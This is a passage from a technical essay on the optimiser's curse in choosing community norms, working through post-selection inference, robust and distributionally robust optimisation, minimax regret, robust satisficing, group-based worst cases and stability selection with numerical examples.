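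The corrections by Gupta and colleagues and by Iyengar and colleagues concern the average error. Andrews and colleagues instead calculate an estimate and a confidence interval that account for how the option won. Suppose an 11 p.m. closing time wins with an estimate of 0.40, the runner-up has 0.28, and each has a standard error of 0.1. To win, the 11 p.m. option needed an estimate above 0.28. The method finds the true value at which half of all estimates above 0.28 would also be above 0.40. That value is 0.38, so the correction is small.

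If the runner-up had scored 0.38, the corrected value would have been 0.07. A narrow win is weak evidence that the winner is good, and it makes the corrected value very sensitive to the exact margin. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It first calculates a wide interval that would be valid whichever option won, then applies the conditional method within it.

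The neighbourhood data show the difference. Andrews and colleagues picked the best neighbourhoods in each of the 50 largest American commuting zones. They estimated how much higher in the national income distribution poor children from these neighbourhoods end up than those from neighbourhoods where families with housing vouchers typically live.

| Method | Average estimated gain (percentile points) | Average width of the confidence interval |
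|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

The corrected estimates still support moving. The uncorrected interval is far too narrow, and the purely conditional one is too wide to be very useful. With a set of 100 norms, the conditional method would be even less informative, because the second-best set usually differs from the best by one marginal norm and so almost always loses by a small margin.

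Correction can also rule out the optimiser's curse as the explanation for a disappointing result. At 12 of the 13 JOBSTART sites, the training had little effect on earnings. At the other, in San Jose, it raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. The US government then funded similar programmes at 12 new sites, where the average effect was −$1,135. San Jose's estimate was so far above the others that correcting for the choice of the best site changed it by at most $3.

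Andrews and colleagues conclude that the programme really worked better in San Jose than elsewhere, perhaps because of its links with local employers. They had to estimate the standard errors from other results in the original report. The conclusion would be overturned only if the standard errors were at least 1.72 times as large, and errors that large would contradict the significance level that the report gave for San Jose. A council that copies another town's best rule should therefore ask what was special about the town, as well as whether the result was luck.

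### Choosing rules that a later test can confirm

Bastani and colleagues criticise methods that act only after the choice, because correcting the estimated value of a poor rule set doesn't produce a better one. They propose inference-aware policy optimisation, which chooses a rule set for both its expected improvement and its chance of passing a later significance test.

The method uses data from people randomly assigned to different treatments with known probabilities. It trains a model on one part of the data to predict outcomes, then finds the policies with the best available trade-offs between expected improvement and the expected z-score, which is the estimated improvement divided by its standard error. The decision maker picks one of these policies and tests it on the rest of the data.

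The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to existing practice and makes a small improvement that is easy to confirm. Increasing the expected gain further makes the improvement harder to confirm. Policies along this trade-off typically assign treatments at random with set probabilities, because evidence about a new policy comes from people whose past treatment resembles what the policy would give them. The policy with the highest expected improvement can be very hard to confirm, and in unusual cases more data lowers its expected z-score.

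Few councils have data from randomly assigned rules. The method also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which is rarely true of a rule about noise or litter. A council that insists on provable improvements will sometimes pass over a better rule whose benefits are hard to measure.

### Which correction suits which purpose

In May 2026, Berman and colleagues compared the main corrections and found that none was best for every purpose. They set seven goals. Three concern the value of the chosen option: a small average error, a small mean squared error (which also rises when estimates vary a lot), and confidence intervals that contain the true value as often as they should. The next three are the same goals for the value of the best option, and the seventh is low regret.

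Most of their simulations had two versions of a product and between 20 and 100 users. The table gives their recommendations for the chosen option and for regret. The gap is the difference between the two true values, divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes.

| Goal | No gap | Gap of 0.2 to 0.5 | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small average error | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
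| Small mean squared error | Shrinkage or bootstrap | Shrinkage or no correction | No correction |
| Reliable intervals | Sample splitting | Empirical likelihood or the Andrews hybrid | No correction |
| Low regret | Makes no difference | No correction | No correction |

Cross-fitting chooses a rule set on one half of the data and scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. The bootstrap uses random redraws from the data to measure how much selection inflates the winner's estimated value, then subtracts that amount. It sometimes corrects too much, and some versions depend heavily on settings for which theory gives little guidance. Berman and colleagues adapted empirical likelihood, a method for computing confidence intervals, to allow for near-ties between rule sets.

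They also simulated tests with 2 to 10 versions, based on data from the commercial platform Optimizely, in which they estimated that 82 per cent of versions had no effect. Cross-fitting again had the smallest average error when there were few versions, but shrinkage and the bootstrap caught up as the number grew. Uncorrected estimates gave the lowest regret throughout.

Correction can increase regret when it leaves less data for making the choice. Suppose two rules differ by 0.1 and the standard error of the measured difference is also 0.1. The expected regret is 0.016 with all the data and 0.024 with half of it. A council can avoid this increase by using all the judgements to choose and splitting them only to estimate the value.

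Shrinkage can still help with choosing, despite the result for regret. Each version there had about the same number of users and therefore about the same noise, and shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged when the noise is equal. In norm selection the noise is often unequal, for instance when one score comes from a survey and another from a single official. Shrinking before the choice is then worthwhile, and the council can still collect fresh judgements afterwards to check how much value to expect from the norms it chose.

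### Errors that the corrections leave in place

All these methods correct for noise, and each depends on further conditions.

| Method | What it assumes | What it can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Known noise and a realistic prior | The choice and the estimate |
| Fresh judgements | New errors unrelated to the old ones | The estimate |
| Cross-validation | Enough data that leaving some out hardly affects the choice | The estimate |
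| Analytical debiasing (Gupta and colleagues) | Unbiased, roughly normal estimates, known noise and many norms | The estimate, and the amount of shrinkage |
| Conditional and hybrid inference | Roughly normal estimates, known noise and a known selection rule | The estimate and its interval |
| Inference-aware optimisation | Randomly assigned past treatments and good predictions | The choice |

None of these methods removes systematic error, because repeated answers to the same question can't reveal an error that they all share. Suppose residents misread a question in a way that raises a rule's score by 0.3. A shrinkage factor of 0.8 still leaves an error of 0.24. A larger survey reduces the noise, which moves the factor towards 1 and leaves nearly all of the 0.3. A fresh survey with the same question repeats the misreading, and a confidence interval built from the answers is centred on the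 wrong value. For the same reason, a correction removed only part of the false gains in the simulated refugee placements.

A council can partly allow for systematic error by treating it as extra noise. Suppose it thinks each norm's score also contains an unrelated systematic error with a standard deviation of 0.3. In the earlier example, the shrinkage factor for the norm with an estimate of 0.7 then falls from 0.80 to 0.55, and its posterior mean falls from 0.56 to 0.39. The council will rely less on that estimate, but the estimate still contains the error, and the figure of 0.3 is a guess that repeating the survey cannot check.

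To measure the error, the council needs a second source that doesn't share it. For example, a panel of residents could hear evidence on 20 of the proposals, discuss them at length and score them. If the panel's scores were 0.2 lower than the survey's on average, the council could subtract 0.2 from every survey score, including those of proposals the panel didn't discuss. This would correct the shared part of the error, provided the panel's scores are closer than the survey's to whatever the council means by true value. The other proposals' scores would still contain errors specific to each proposal.

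## Choosing rules that hold up under the worst plausible estimates

A council may have no realistic prior for its estimates and no second source that would reveal a systematic error, but it may still be able to say how far off each estimate could plausibly be. Robust optimisation uses those limits. The council specifies an uncertainty set, which contains every combination of true scores it considers plausible. The solver then looks for the permitted norm system whose lowest total over that set is highest.

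If the true scores lie in the uncertainty set, every norm system, including the one the solver picks, is guaranteed to be worth at least its lowest total in that set. This holds whatever caused the errors. For example, if residents misread a question in a way that raises a rule's score by 0.3, a range that extends at least 0.3 below the estimate still allows for the mistake. The examples with norms below are original calculations.

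### Planning for a limited number of shortfalls

The oldest version, Soyster's from 1973, assumes that every uncertain number takes its worst value at once. This is very cautious, since a hundred estimates will rarely all be as wrong as they could be. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, made the level of caution adjustable. The decision maker picks a number Γ (gamma), and the solver allows for every case in which at most Γ of the estimates fall short.

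Write vᵢ for the estimate of norm i and dᵢ for its largest plausible shortfall. The problem becomes

maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ − (sum of the Γ largest shortfalls among the chosen norms)

with the same constraints as before. Setting Γ to 0 gives the ordinary problem, and setting it to the number of norms gives Soyster's.

Suppose four norms have estimates of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 and possible shortfalls of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. Norms 1 and 2 are incompatible. The ordinary solver picks norms 1, 3 and 4, whose estimates total 1.9. The table compares that set with the next-best set.

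| Γ | Guarantee of {1, 3, 4} | Guarantee of {2, 3, 4} |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

With a Γ of 1, the worst case for the ordinary choice is a shortfall of 0.9 in norm 1, and the worst case for {2, 3, 4} is a shortfall of 0.3 in norm 4. The robust solver therefore picks {2, 3, 4}, which has 0.2 less estimated value than the ordinary choice but 0.4 more guaranteed value.

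### Solving the robust problem with the ordinary solver

The solver can't simply subtract the Γ largest shortfalls in advance, because which shortfalls count depends on which norms it chooses. Bertsimas and Sim get around this with a threshold θ. For any θ of zero or more, the Γ largest shortfalls of a set add up to at most

Γθ + Σ max(dᵢ − θ, 0), summed over the chosen norms

because each shortfall is at most θ plus its own excess over θ. The two quantities are equal when θ is the Γth largest shortfall in the set, or 0 if the set has fewer than Γ norms. The only thresholds worth trying are therefore the n shortfalls and 0.

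For each threshold θ, the solver lowers each norm's estimate by however much its shortfall exceeds θ, solves the ordinary problem with the lowered estimates, and subtracts Γθ from the total. The best of the n + 1 results is the answer. With the four norms and Γ = 1, the five runs are as follows.

| θ | Reduced estimates of norms 1 to 4 | Best set | Total | Total minus θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | {1, 3, 4} | 1.9 | 1.0 |
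| 0.3 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | {2, 3, 4} | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | {2, 3, 4} | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 | {2, 3, 4} | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | {2, 3, 4} | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*Robust discrete optimization and network flows* (2003), by the same authors, proves that at most n + 1 runs are enough for any problem with yes-or-no choices and errors only in the objective. Norm selection is such a problem, because the council knows which norms are incompatible and only the scores are in doubt. Every run has the original constraints, so an existing norm-selection program needs no changes. Serramia and colleagues needed about 7 seconds for the hardest problems with 1,000 norms, so 1,001 runs would take about two hours.

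The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Robust Optimization* also give a version that solves the whole problem as a single integer program with some extra variables. *A Note on the Bertsimas & Sim Algorithm for Robust Combinatorial Optimization Problems* extends the threshold method to several groups of variables, each with its own level of caution. A council could use this to set one Γ for norms scored in a survey and a higher one for norms scored by a single official.

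### Choosing Γ

If the errors are independent and symmetric around the estimates, they partly cancel, so a moderate Γ gives nearly full protection. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a Γ of 8.4 is enough for 10 uncertain numbers if the decision maker accepts a 1 per cent chance that the guarantee fails. The required Γ rises to 24.3 for 100 numbers and 33.9 for 200.

These figures are less reliable for norm selection than they look. They don't hold if one generous annotator scored all the norms, because then all the estimates can be too high at once. They also depend on the true scores being equally likely to lie above or below the estimates, which is no longer true of the norms the solver picks.

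In the example of 100 worthless norms, each estimate has a standard error of 0.3. If the council allows for a shortfall of 0.6, or two standard errors, in every norm at once, the solver adopts only norms with estimates above 0.6. On average it adopts 2.3 norms with a guaranteed total of 0.25, whereas the ordinary solver adopted 50 norms with an estimated total of 12. This removes nearly all the disappointment. But every adopted norm still falls short of its guaranteed score, which is positive, because its true score is zero.

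A range of two standard errors covers 97.7 per cent of norms fixed in advance, but with 100 norms there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one lies outside it. To be 95 per cent sure of covering all 100, the council would have to allow for 3.3 standard errors. The guarantee would then hold whichever norms were selected. However, a norm with a true score of 0.5, which the ordinary solver adopts 95 per cent of the time, would be adopted only 5 per cent of the time.

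### A worst case over possible populations

Robust optimisation treats all the combinations in the uncertainty set alike, however unlikely some are. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2025), gives this as one reason it can be too conservative. Distributionally robust optimisation instead uses a set of plausible probability distributions. In a residents' survey, each distribution describes a possible population by giving the share of residents who hold each combination of opinions. The solver looks for the norm system with the highest average value in its least favourable population.

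The set includes every distribution within some radius of the distribution observed in the survey. The radius and the way of measuring distance determine what the council is protecting itself against.

*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) derives a distance from a requirement about disappointment. It defines out-of-sample disappointment as the probability that the chosen decision's true expected cost exceeds its predicted cost. For rules, this is the probability that the chosen set is worth less than predicted, whereas post-decision disappointment is the size of the shortfall. Plain averages do badly by this measure. Even for a rule fixed in advance, the probability of disappointment approaches one half as the survey grows, because an average is about as likely to be too high as too low.

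Van Parys and colleagues therefore require the probability to shrink roughly like e^(−rT) as the number of respondents T grows, whatever the true population is. They then look for the least cautious method that meets this requirement. The answer is to predict the worst average value over all populations p that satisfy

Σ p̂ᵢ log(p̂ᵢ / pᵢ) ≤ r, summed over the possible answers i

and to choose the decision with the best prediction. Here p̂ᵢ is the share of respondents who gave answer i, and the sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the language model experiments, also called relative entropy. Any other method that makes a more optimistic prediction, even for a single possible survey result, must break the requirement. The result covers every method that depends continuously on the survey shares, and it allows a finite list of options, so it applies to norm systems.

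However, the theorem only compares the predictions of different methods and doesn't show that the chosen rules are better. A council could fully meet the requirement and still pick a mediocre set of rules, as long as it predicted little benefit from them.

Van Parys and colleagues also prove that, for a survey of fixed size T with d possible answers, the probability of disappointment is at most (T + 1)ᵈ × e^(−rT). With one question, five possible answers and 1,000 respondents, an r of 0.04 brings this bound down to 0.4 per cent. If opinion is evenly divided between the two ends of the scale, that r lowers the predicted score by 0.28, almost nine standard errors. Ten such questions have nearly ten million possible combinations of answers, so the bound becomes uninformative. The result is more useful for justifying the choice of this distance than for setting the radius.

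The bound also assumes that respondents answer independently. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (Li, Sutter and Kuhn, 2021) extends the large-sample guarantee to sequences in which each observation depends on the one before. An online consultation might produce such a sequence if residents read the latest comment before writing their own.

### What the distance does to the choice

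The Wasserstein distance is an alternative to relative entropy. It is the smallest average amount by which people's scores must move to turn one population into another. If an adversary may move people's scores by an average of r, the largest possible loss for a chosen set of k norms depends on how the council measures a movement that affects several norms.

| Measure of a movement | The adversary's best move | Loss for a set of k norms |
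|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | Lower one chosen norm by r | r |
| Straight-line (Euclidean) distance | Lower each chosen norm by r/√k | r√k |
| Largest single change | Lower each chosen norm by r | rk |

Kuhn and colleagues give a general rule that the loss is at most r times the fastest rate at which the set's value can change per unit of movement. The loss equals that amount if the cost function is convex and scores are unbounded. Real judgements lie between −1 and 1, so the true worst-case loss can be smaller.

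A constant penalty leaves the ranking of all non-empty sets unchanged, so the council promises less but chooses the same norms, unless it now prefers to adopt none. A penalty proportional to size subtracts r from every norm's estimate, so marginal norms drop out. The square-root penalty lies in between, because each extra norm adds less to it than the last.

None of the three distinguishes a reliable estimate from an unreliable one. With a penalty of 0.45 per norm, the solver would choose norms 1 and 3 from the earlier example, even though norm 1 has by far the least reliable estimate. The council can fix this by dividing each norm's change by its plausible shortfall dᵢ before measuring the distance. With a radius of 1, measuring distance by the sum of the scaled changes gives a penalty equal to the largest shortfall in the set, which is the Bertsimas and Sim penalty for Γ = 1. Measuring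 it by the largest scaled change gives a penalty equal to the sum of all the shortfalls, which is Soyster's penalty.

### Penalising disagreement

A divergence, such as relative entropy, measures how much the shares of people holding each opinion change. Suppose an adversary may reweight the respondents, changing respondent j's weight by a fraction fⱼ. These fractions must average zero, so that the total weight stays the same, and their squares must average at most r. This limit defines the Pearson χ² (chi-squared) divergence ball.

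The set's average score falls by the average of −fⱼ times respondent j's score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this drop is at most √r times the standard deviation of the respondents' scores. The adversary reaches this maximum by shifting weight from people who like the set to people who dislike it, in proportion to how strongly they feel, provided nobody's weight becomes negative. Kuhn and colleagues show that other smooth divergences have nearly the same effect when r is small.

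Suppose two rules each have an average rating of 0.2. Everybody rates the first at 0.2, while 60 per cent rate the second at 1 and 40 per cent rate it at −1. If √r is 0.3, the first rule keeps its score of 0.2. The second rule's score drops to −0.09, because the adversary can cut its supporters' share from 60 to 45 per cent.

For a set of rules, the penalty depends on how much residents' totals vary. When two rules both split opinion 60 to 40 in this way, the pair's worst-case score is −0.19 if the same 40 per cent of residents oppose both, and 0.16 if different people oppose each. The average total is 0.4 in both cases, so the ordinary alignment score is the same. The penalty favours packages in which nobody loses every time, which many people would want for reasons unrelated to error. With the penalty, a set's score is no longer the sum of its rules' separate scores, so the original program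 no longer applies.

Whether the penalty treats disagreement as error depends on how the radius r changes with the number of respondents. If r is inversely proportional to that number, the penalty is a fixed number of standard errors, and disagreement matters only because it makes the average noisier. With 200 respondents and a penalty of 1.64 standard errors, the divided rule would still score 0.09. If r stays constant, the penalty remains even after a perfect census. In that case, the council should state that it is penalizing rules because it dislikes divisiveness.

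A ball that only reweights respondents also can't account for people the survey missed, such as night-shift workers if none of them answered. Van Parys and colleagues avoid this by measuring relative entropy in the other direction, which lets the plausible populations include opinions that nobody in the sample expressed.

### Disappointment that remains

Distributionally robust choices can still disappoint on average. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, simulated a shop that sets prices and stock levels for three products whose demand depends on the prices. They compared a model whose set of plausible demand distributions ignored that dependence with one whose set changed with the prices. They optimized using 100 past demand scenarios, then tested the resulting choices on new ones.

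Both models underestimated the shop's eventual costs. Letting the set of plausible distributions vary with the prices reduced this disappointment by up to 65 per cent, but the medium and large problems took 2 to 25 times as long to solve. Some disappointment probably remained partly because the plausible distributions contained only demand levels from the 100 scenarios, so none of them could be the true distribution.

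Rules can change people's opinions. Residents who have lived with late music for a year may judge it differently from those who answered the survey. A council that expects this should allow a wider range of plausible estimates for rules that would change people's lives a lot than for rules that would barely affect them.

### The cost of being cautious

Critics of robust optimisation usually complain that it guards against disasters that rarely happen. A cautious enough council would adopt no rules, because any rule could score below 0, the guaranteed score for having none.

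Tests at moderate levels of caution are more encouraging. MIT OpenCourseWare describes choosing from 200 items whose weights could each be up to 10 per cent off, subject to a total weight limit. A council with a fixed budget and uncertain costs for each norm has the same problem. Ignoring the errors left a 50 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. Setting Γ to about 37 lowered that chance to 0.6 per cent and reduced the total value of the chosen items by only 1.5 per cent. Protecting against every possible error reduced the value by 5.5 per cent.

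In another test, the solver had to pick 100 of 200 items at the lowest total cost, and each item's cost could rise. A Γ of 20 raised the planned cost by 1.1 per cent and reduced the standard deviation of the actual cost by 5.8 per cent. A Γ of 100 raised the planned cost by 20 per cent and reduced the standard deviation by 32 per cent. In both tests, a little protection worsened the planned result only slightly. The errors were independent of the choice, so the tests don't include the effect of selection.

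Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, support moderate caution for a decision maker who starts with a prior. They find that a distributionally robust version of the Bayesian problem makes a near-optimal trade-off between expected cost and sensitivity to errors in the model. This approach would suit a council that has shrunk its estimates but doubts its prior. The council shouldn't also subtract a full allowance for survey noise, because shrinkage has already corrected for that noise.

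Local knowledge can reduce the loss further. Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, considers a decision maker who doubts that any option could be much better than the best existing one. The solver can then discard every combination of true values in which some option would be that good. Suppose the survey puts the merit of late music between −0.6 and 0.2, and that permission scores this merit while prohibition scores its negative. Permission could score as low as −0.6, but only if prohibition would score 0.6. Officials who have run the park for years may doubt that any rule on music would score above 0.2. If they're right, permission can score no lower than −0.2.

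The best available guarantee doesn't improve in this case, because adopting neither rule already guarantees 0. Sturt proves that when finding an option's worst case is a convex problem, the largest possible improvement is the difference between what someone could guarantee by choosing after learning the true values and what they could guarantee by choosing beforehand. For the four norms, with a Γ of 1 and partial shortfalls allowed, these guarantees are 1.47 and 1.40, so such a belief could add at most 0.07. Sturt recommends showing the decision maker how each option's guarantee changes with the belief, since the belief may be wrong.

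### New rules and rules for small groups

Choosing rules by their worst plausible value favours those that people have already studied, because their estimates are less uncertain. Suppose an existing rule has an estimated value of 0.5 that could be too high by 0.1, and a new rule that can't be combined with it has an estimated value of 0.9 that could be too high by 0.6. The robust choice is the existing rule, because its worst plausible value is 0.4 and the new rule's is 0.3. But if both estimates are right on average, even after selection, the town loses an average of 0.4 by keeping the existing rule.

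Some of this preference is justified, because it offsets the ordinary solver's bias towards noisy estimates. But the robust solver can correct much more than shrinkage would. Kuhn and colleagues link the extra caution to ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture, and rhesus macaques have a similar preference. The attitude is common, but a public authority still needs a reason to act on it.

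The preference is hardest to defend when a rule mainly affects a small group. If a survey of 400 people includes 16 wheelchair users, an estimate based on their answers has a standard error five times as large as one based on all 400. A robust solver would tend to reject a rule on ramps for that reason alone. Surveying more wheelchair users would fix this much faster than enlarging the general survey.

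Under the alignment score, having no rule is worth exactly 0, with no possible shortfall. If leaving late music unregulated could turn out badly, the council should list "no rule" as a candidate with its own estimate and range, so that the comparison includes the risk of doing nothing.

### When the ranking of values is uncertain

An error in the ranking of values affects many norms at once, so a limit on the number of shortfalls doesn't describe it well. The council can instead list the plausible rankings, score every norm under each, and choose the set whose lowest total is highest. To do this, the solver maximises a new variable t, with one constraint per ranking requiring the set's total under that ranking to be at least t. Four values have only 24 strict rankings, so these constraints add little to the program's size.

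Planning for the worst case over a list of possibilities can still make a problem much harder. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, finding a shortest path this way becomes NP-hard with only two possible sets of costs. Norm selection is already NP-hard, so planning for the worst case adds less difficulty there.

Each ranking's relevances first need to be divided by their sum. Under the formula of Serramia and colleagues, the relevances of four strictly ranked values add up to 15, but those of four equally ranked values add up to only 4. Without this step, the worst case would mostly reflect the strict ranking because its numbers are larger.

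In the litter example, the duty to clean litter in one's way scores 0.3 if civility counts double and −0.6 if timeliness does. In the same two cases, permission to kick litter aside scores −1 and 1, and the duty to clean all litter scores 0 and −1.5. The robust choice is to adopt no rule. This would be true even if the council were 90 per cent sure that civility counts double, although the duty to clean litter in one's way would then have an expected score of 0.21.

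Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, is meant to be less pessimistic. An option's regret in each plausible case is how far it falls short of the best option in that case, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Adopting no rule is again the choice, with a largest regret of 1, because permission to kick would have scored 1 if timeliness came first. The largest regret is 1.3 for permission and 1.6 for the duty to clean litter in one's way.

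If the town has to adopt a rule, however, minimax regret picks permission to kick, whose worst score is −1. An official who assumed that civility came first would pick the duty to clean litter in one's way, whose worst score is −0.6. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) describes this as a general weakness. Minimax regret gives as much weight to missed opportunities as to losses, so it can protect people less than ignoring the uncertainty would. In the paper's example of where to place a delivery hub, the minimax-regret location had a higher worst-case cost at every level of error than the location chosen by ignoring the uncertainty.

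### Errors of unknown size

All these methods require knowing how wrong the estimates could be. Statistics provides an answer for the average of a random sample, but there may be no answer for a language model's judgements. Kurtz and van Parys call such estimates "wild", meaning that they're usually accurate but only enormous errors can be ruled out. A robust guarantee that covers all the remaining possible errors is then too weak to be useful.

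In robust satisficing, the decision maker sets a target instead of an error size. Among the options that meet the target if the estimates are right, the solver selects the one whose value drops below the target most slowly as the error grows. For the four norms with a Γ of 1, the guarantee is 1.9 − 0.9γ for {1, 3, 4} and 1.7 − 0.3γ for {2, 3, 4}, where γ is the error as a fraction of the largest plausible shortfall. The solver selects {2, 3, 4} if the target is 1.6, but at 1.8 it selects {1, 3, 4}, the only set that qualifies.

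A council could base the target on what its existing rules achieve, which seems easier than choosing an error size. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under mild conditions, a satisficing choice is also a robust choice for some error size that the target implies, so a council that picks a target also picks an error size without knowing it.

Their proof requires the options to form a convex set, so that any mixture of two options is also available. Norm systems don't form a convex set, because a norm is either in force or not. Satisficing can then choose a set that no robust solver would. Suppose a further permitted set has an estimate of 1.75 and a guarantee of 1.1 at full error. With a target of 1.72, satisficing picks this set because {2, 3, 4} misses the target by 0.02, yet at every error size one of the other two sets has a higher guarantee. A council that uses a target should check whether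 moving it slightly changes the choice.

Kurtz and van Parys propose choosing the option that stays close to the best guarantee at every error size. In the same example without the further set, {2, 3, 4} is furthest below the best guarantee when there is no error, by 0.2. The other set is 0.4 below it at full error. Their method therefore picks {2, 3, 4}, and the council doesn't have to say how likely each error size is.

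The council still has to say how far the range extends. If the error could reach at most half of the assumed shortfalls, {1, 3, 4} would never be more than 0.1 below the best guarantee, and the method would pick it instead. The choice changes at two thirds of the assumed shortfalls, so officials don't need to settle on an exact figure. They need only decide whether the errors could be larger than that, which they can at least discuss.

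### Who the worst case protects

The council can also take the worst case over groups of residents. It scores each norm system separately for each group and uses the same program as for uncertain rankings to choose the system that gives the worst-off group the highest score. The aim is then to treat people fairly as well as to guard against error.

Suppose one norm system is worth 0.6 to 95 per cent of residents and −0.1 to the rest, and another is worth 0.1 to everybody. The first has the higher average, 0.565 against 0.1, but the second is better if we compare the systems by their value to the worst-off group. People who give priority to the worst off may accept that result. Others will object that it lets a mild loss for one resident in 20 outweigh a large gain for the other 19.

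The result also depends on how the groups are drawn. If the council divides residents by neighbourhood, and the people who lose are spread evenly across the town, every neighbourhood averages 0.565 and the first system wins, although regrouping doesn't change which residents lose under it. An official who wants a particular result can often get it by choosing the groups.

Small groups create a statistical problem too. Because the solver uses the lowest estimated score, it tends to protect whichever group's score is most underestimated. Suppose a norm system has the same true value for five groups, but the survey has 25 respondents from one group and 400 from each of the others. The small group will appear to be the worst off about 40 per cent of the time, twice as often as if all five were surveyed equally well. The council might then give up rules that benefit everybody to fix a disadvantage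 that doesn't exist.

A compromise is to require a minimum score for every group and choose the norm system with the highest total among those that meet it. In the example, a minimum of −0.15 would permit the first norm system and a minimum of 0 would rule it out, so the council has to state how large a loss it finds acceptable. But the minimum applies to estimated scores, so it favours overestimated norm systems, just as a limit on estimated risk does.

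A divergence ball is less open to manipulation because nobody has to name the groups. The adversary can shift weight to anybody who dislikes the rules, but the radius limits how much weight a small minority can gain. With √r at 0.3, a group making up 5 per cent of respondents can receive at most about 12 per cent of the weight. That isn't enough to change the choice between the two norm systems, whose worst-case scores would be about 0.52 and 0.1. A town that wants to protect such a small group has to name it and survey enough of its members to know how the rules affect them.

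## Limiting the search and testing rules in stages

Without changing its estimates, a council can also check how easily the solver's choice changes, restrict what the solver may choose, and enact rules provisionally until their effects are known. As before, calculations without a named source are original and assume independent, normally distributed errors.

### Solving the program many times

The easiest check needs no new data. The analyst draws half the survey respondents at random, recalculates every score from their answers and runs the solver. The analyst repeats this several hundred times, drawing a new half each time, and counts how often the solver chose each norm. At 7 seconds a run, 500 runs take about an hour.

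Meinshausen and Bühlmann developed this method in *Stability Selection* (2008) to find the relevant variables in a statistical model. They keep the variables that are selected in more than a set share of the runs. In one test, they took data on 4,088 genes in a bacterium that produces vitamin B2 and made all but six of the genes irrelevant by shuffling their data. A standard method included 14 of the shuffled genes in its model. The four genes that the runs selected most often were all unshuffled.

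The share of runs in which a norm appears shows how secure its recommendation is. For a norm that conflicts with no others, this share depends only on its estimate divided by its standard error. With a standard error of 0.1, the Czech permission to adopt, which scored 0.07, would appear in 76 per cent of runs, and the Swedish one, which scored 0.56, would appear in practically all of them.

However, a high count is weaker evidence than it looks. A worthless norm is equally likely to get any count from 0 to 100 per cent, so about ten of 100 worthless norms would reach 90 per cent. Requiring a count of 90 per cent has the same effect as subtracting 1.28 standard errors from every estimate. A good norm whose true score is one standard error above zero would pass 39 per cent of the time, whereas the ordinary solver adopts it 84 per cent of the time.

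Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove a limit on the number of false picks. If each run chooses A of the N candidates on average, and a norm must appear in a share c of the runs, the expected number of worthless norms that pass is at most

A² / ((2c − 1) × N)

With 100 candidate norms, 50 choices per run and a required share of 0.9, the limit is 31. With only ten choices per run, it drops to 1.25. The proof assumes that the worthless norms are statistically interchangeable, which is false if some have noisier scores than others. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) describes a variant that runs the selection on both halves of each split.

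If the required share of runs is above one half, the norms that pass cannot conflict, because two incompatible norms never appear in the same run and so can't both appear in more than half of them. The norms that pass could still slightly exceed a budget, so the council would have to check for that.

Qian, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Subsampled Ensemble Can Improve Generalization Tail Exponentially*, count whole solutions instead and pick the most frequent one. They prove that the chance of a bad choice falls exponentially as the data grow relative to the size of each sample. This result requires the most common solution to turn up more often than all the bad ones together. With 100 compatible norms, hardly any exact set would turn up twice. Their second method avoids this by collecting the winning sets, scoring them on further random samples, and picking the one most often within a small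 margin of the best.

The second method beat a single run of the solver on all four discrete problems that Qian and colleagues tested. Simple voting did slightly worse than a single run on small samples when several solutions were equally good. A council should expect a smaller improvement, because all four problems had heavy-tailed data and judgements between −1 and 1 don't have heavy tails.

These methods draw respondents without replacement. *Uses of Sub-sample Estimates to Reduce Errors in Stochastic Optimization Models* (2023) warns that drawing with replacement, as the bootstrap does, can give inconsistent results when the best solution lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow. Neither kind of resampling can detect an error that all respondents share, or test a score that a single official guessed.

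### Listing the near-best rule sets

With the data fixed, the council can ask how many other rule sets score nearly as well as the best one. The analyst runs the solver once to find the highest total, then replaces the objective with a constraint that the total must come within some margin of the highest total. A program lists every rule set that meets the constraints.

The list of near-optimal solutions can be very long. *DiversiTree* (Ahanor, Medal and Trapp, 2022) mentions a routing problem and a facility-location problem that each have more than 10,000 solutions within 1 per cent of the optimum. In norm selection, suppose the best set has a total score of 12 and includes ten compatible norms that score 0.01 each. Dropping any combination of those ten lowers the total by at most 0.1, so at least 1,024 sets are within 1 per cent of the best.

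Most of those sets differ only in trivial ways. Ahanor and colleagues therefore steer the search towards solutions unlike the ones already found, which made their lists 12 to 190 per cent more diverse than those of two existing methods. A short, varied list lets people apply considerations that are hard to model. If somebody raises an objection that the program doesn't account for, another set on the list may already avoid it.

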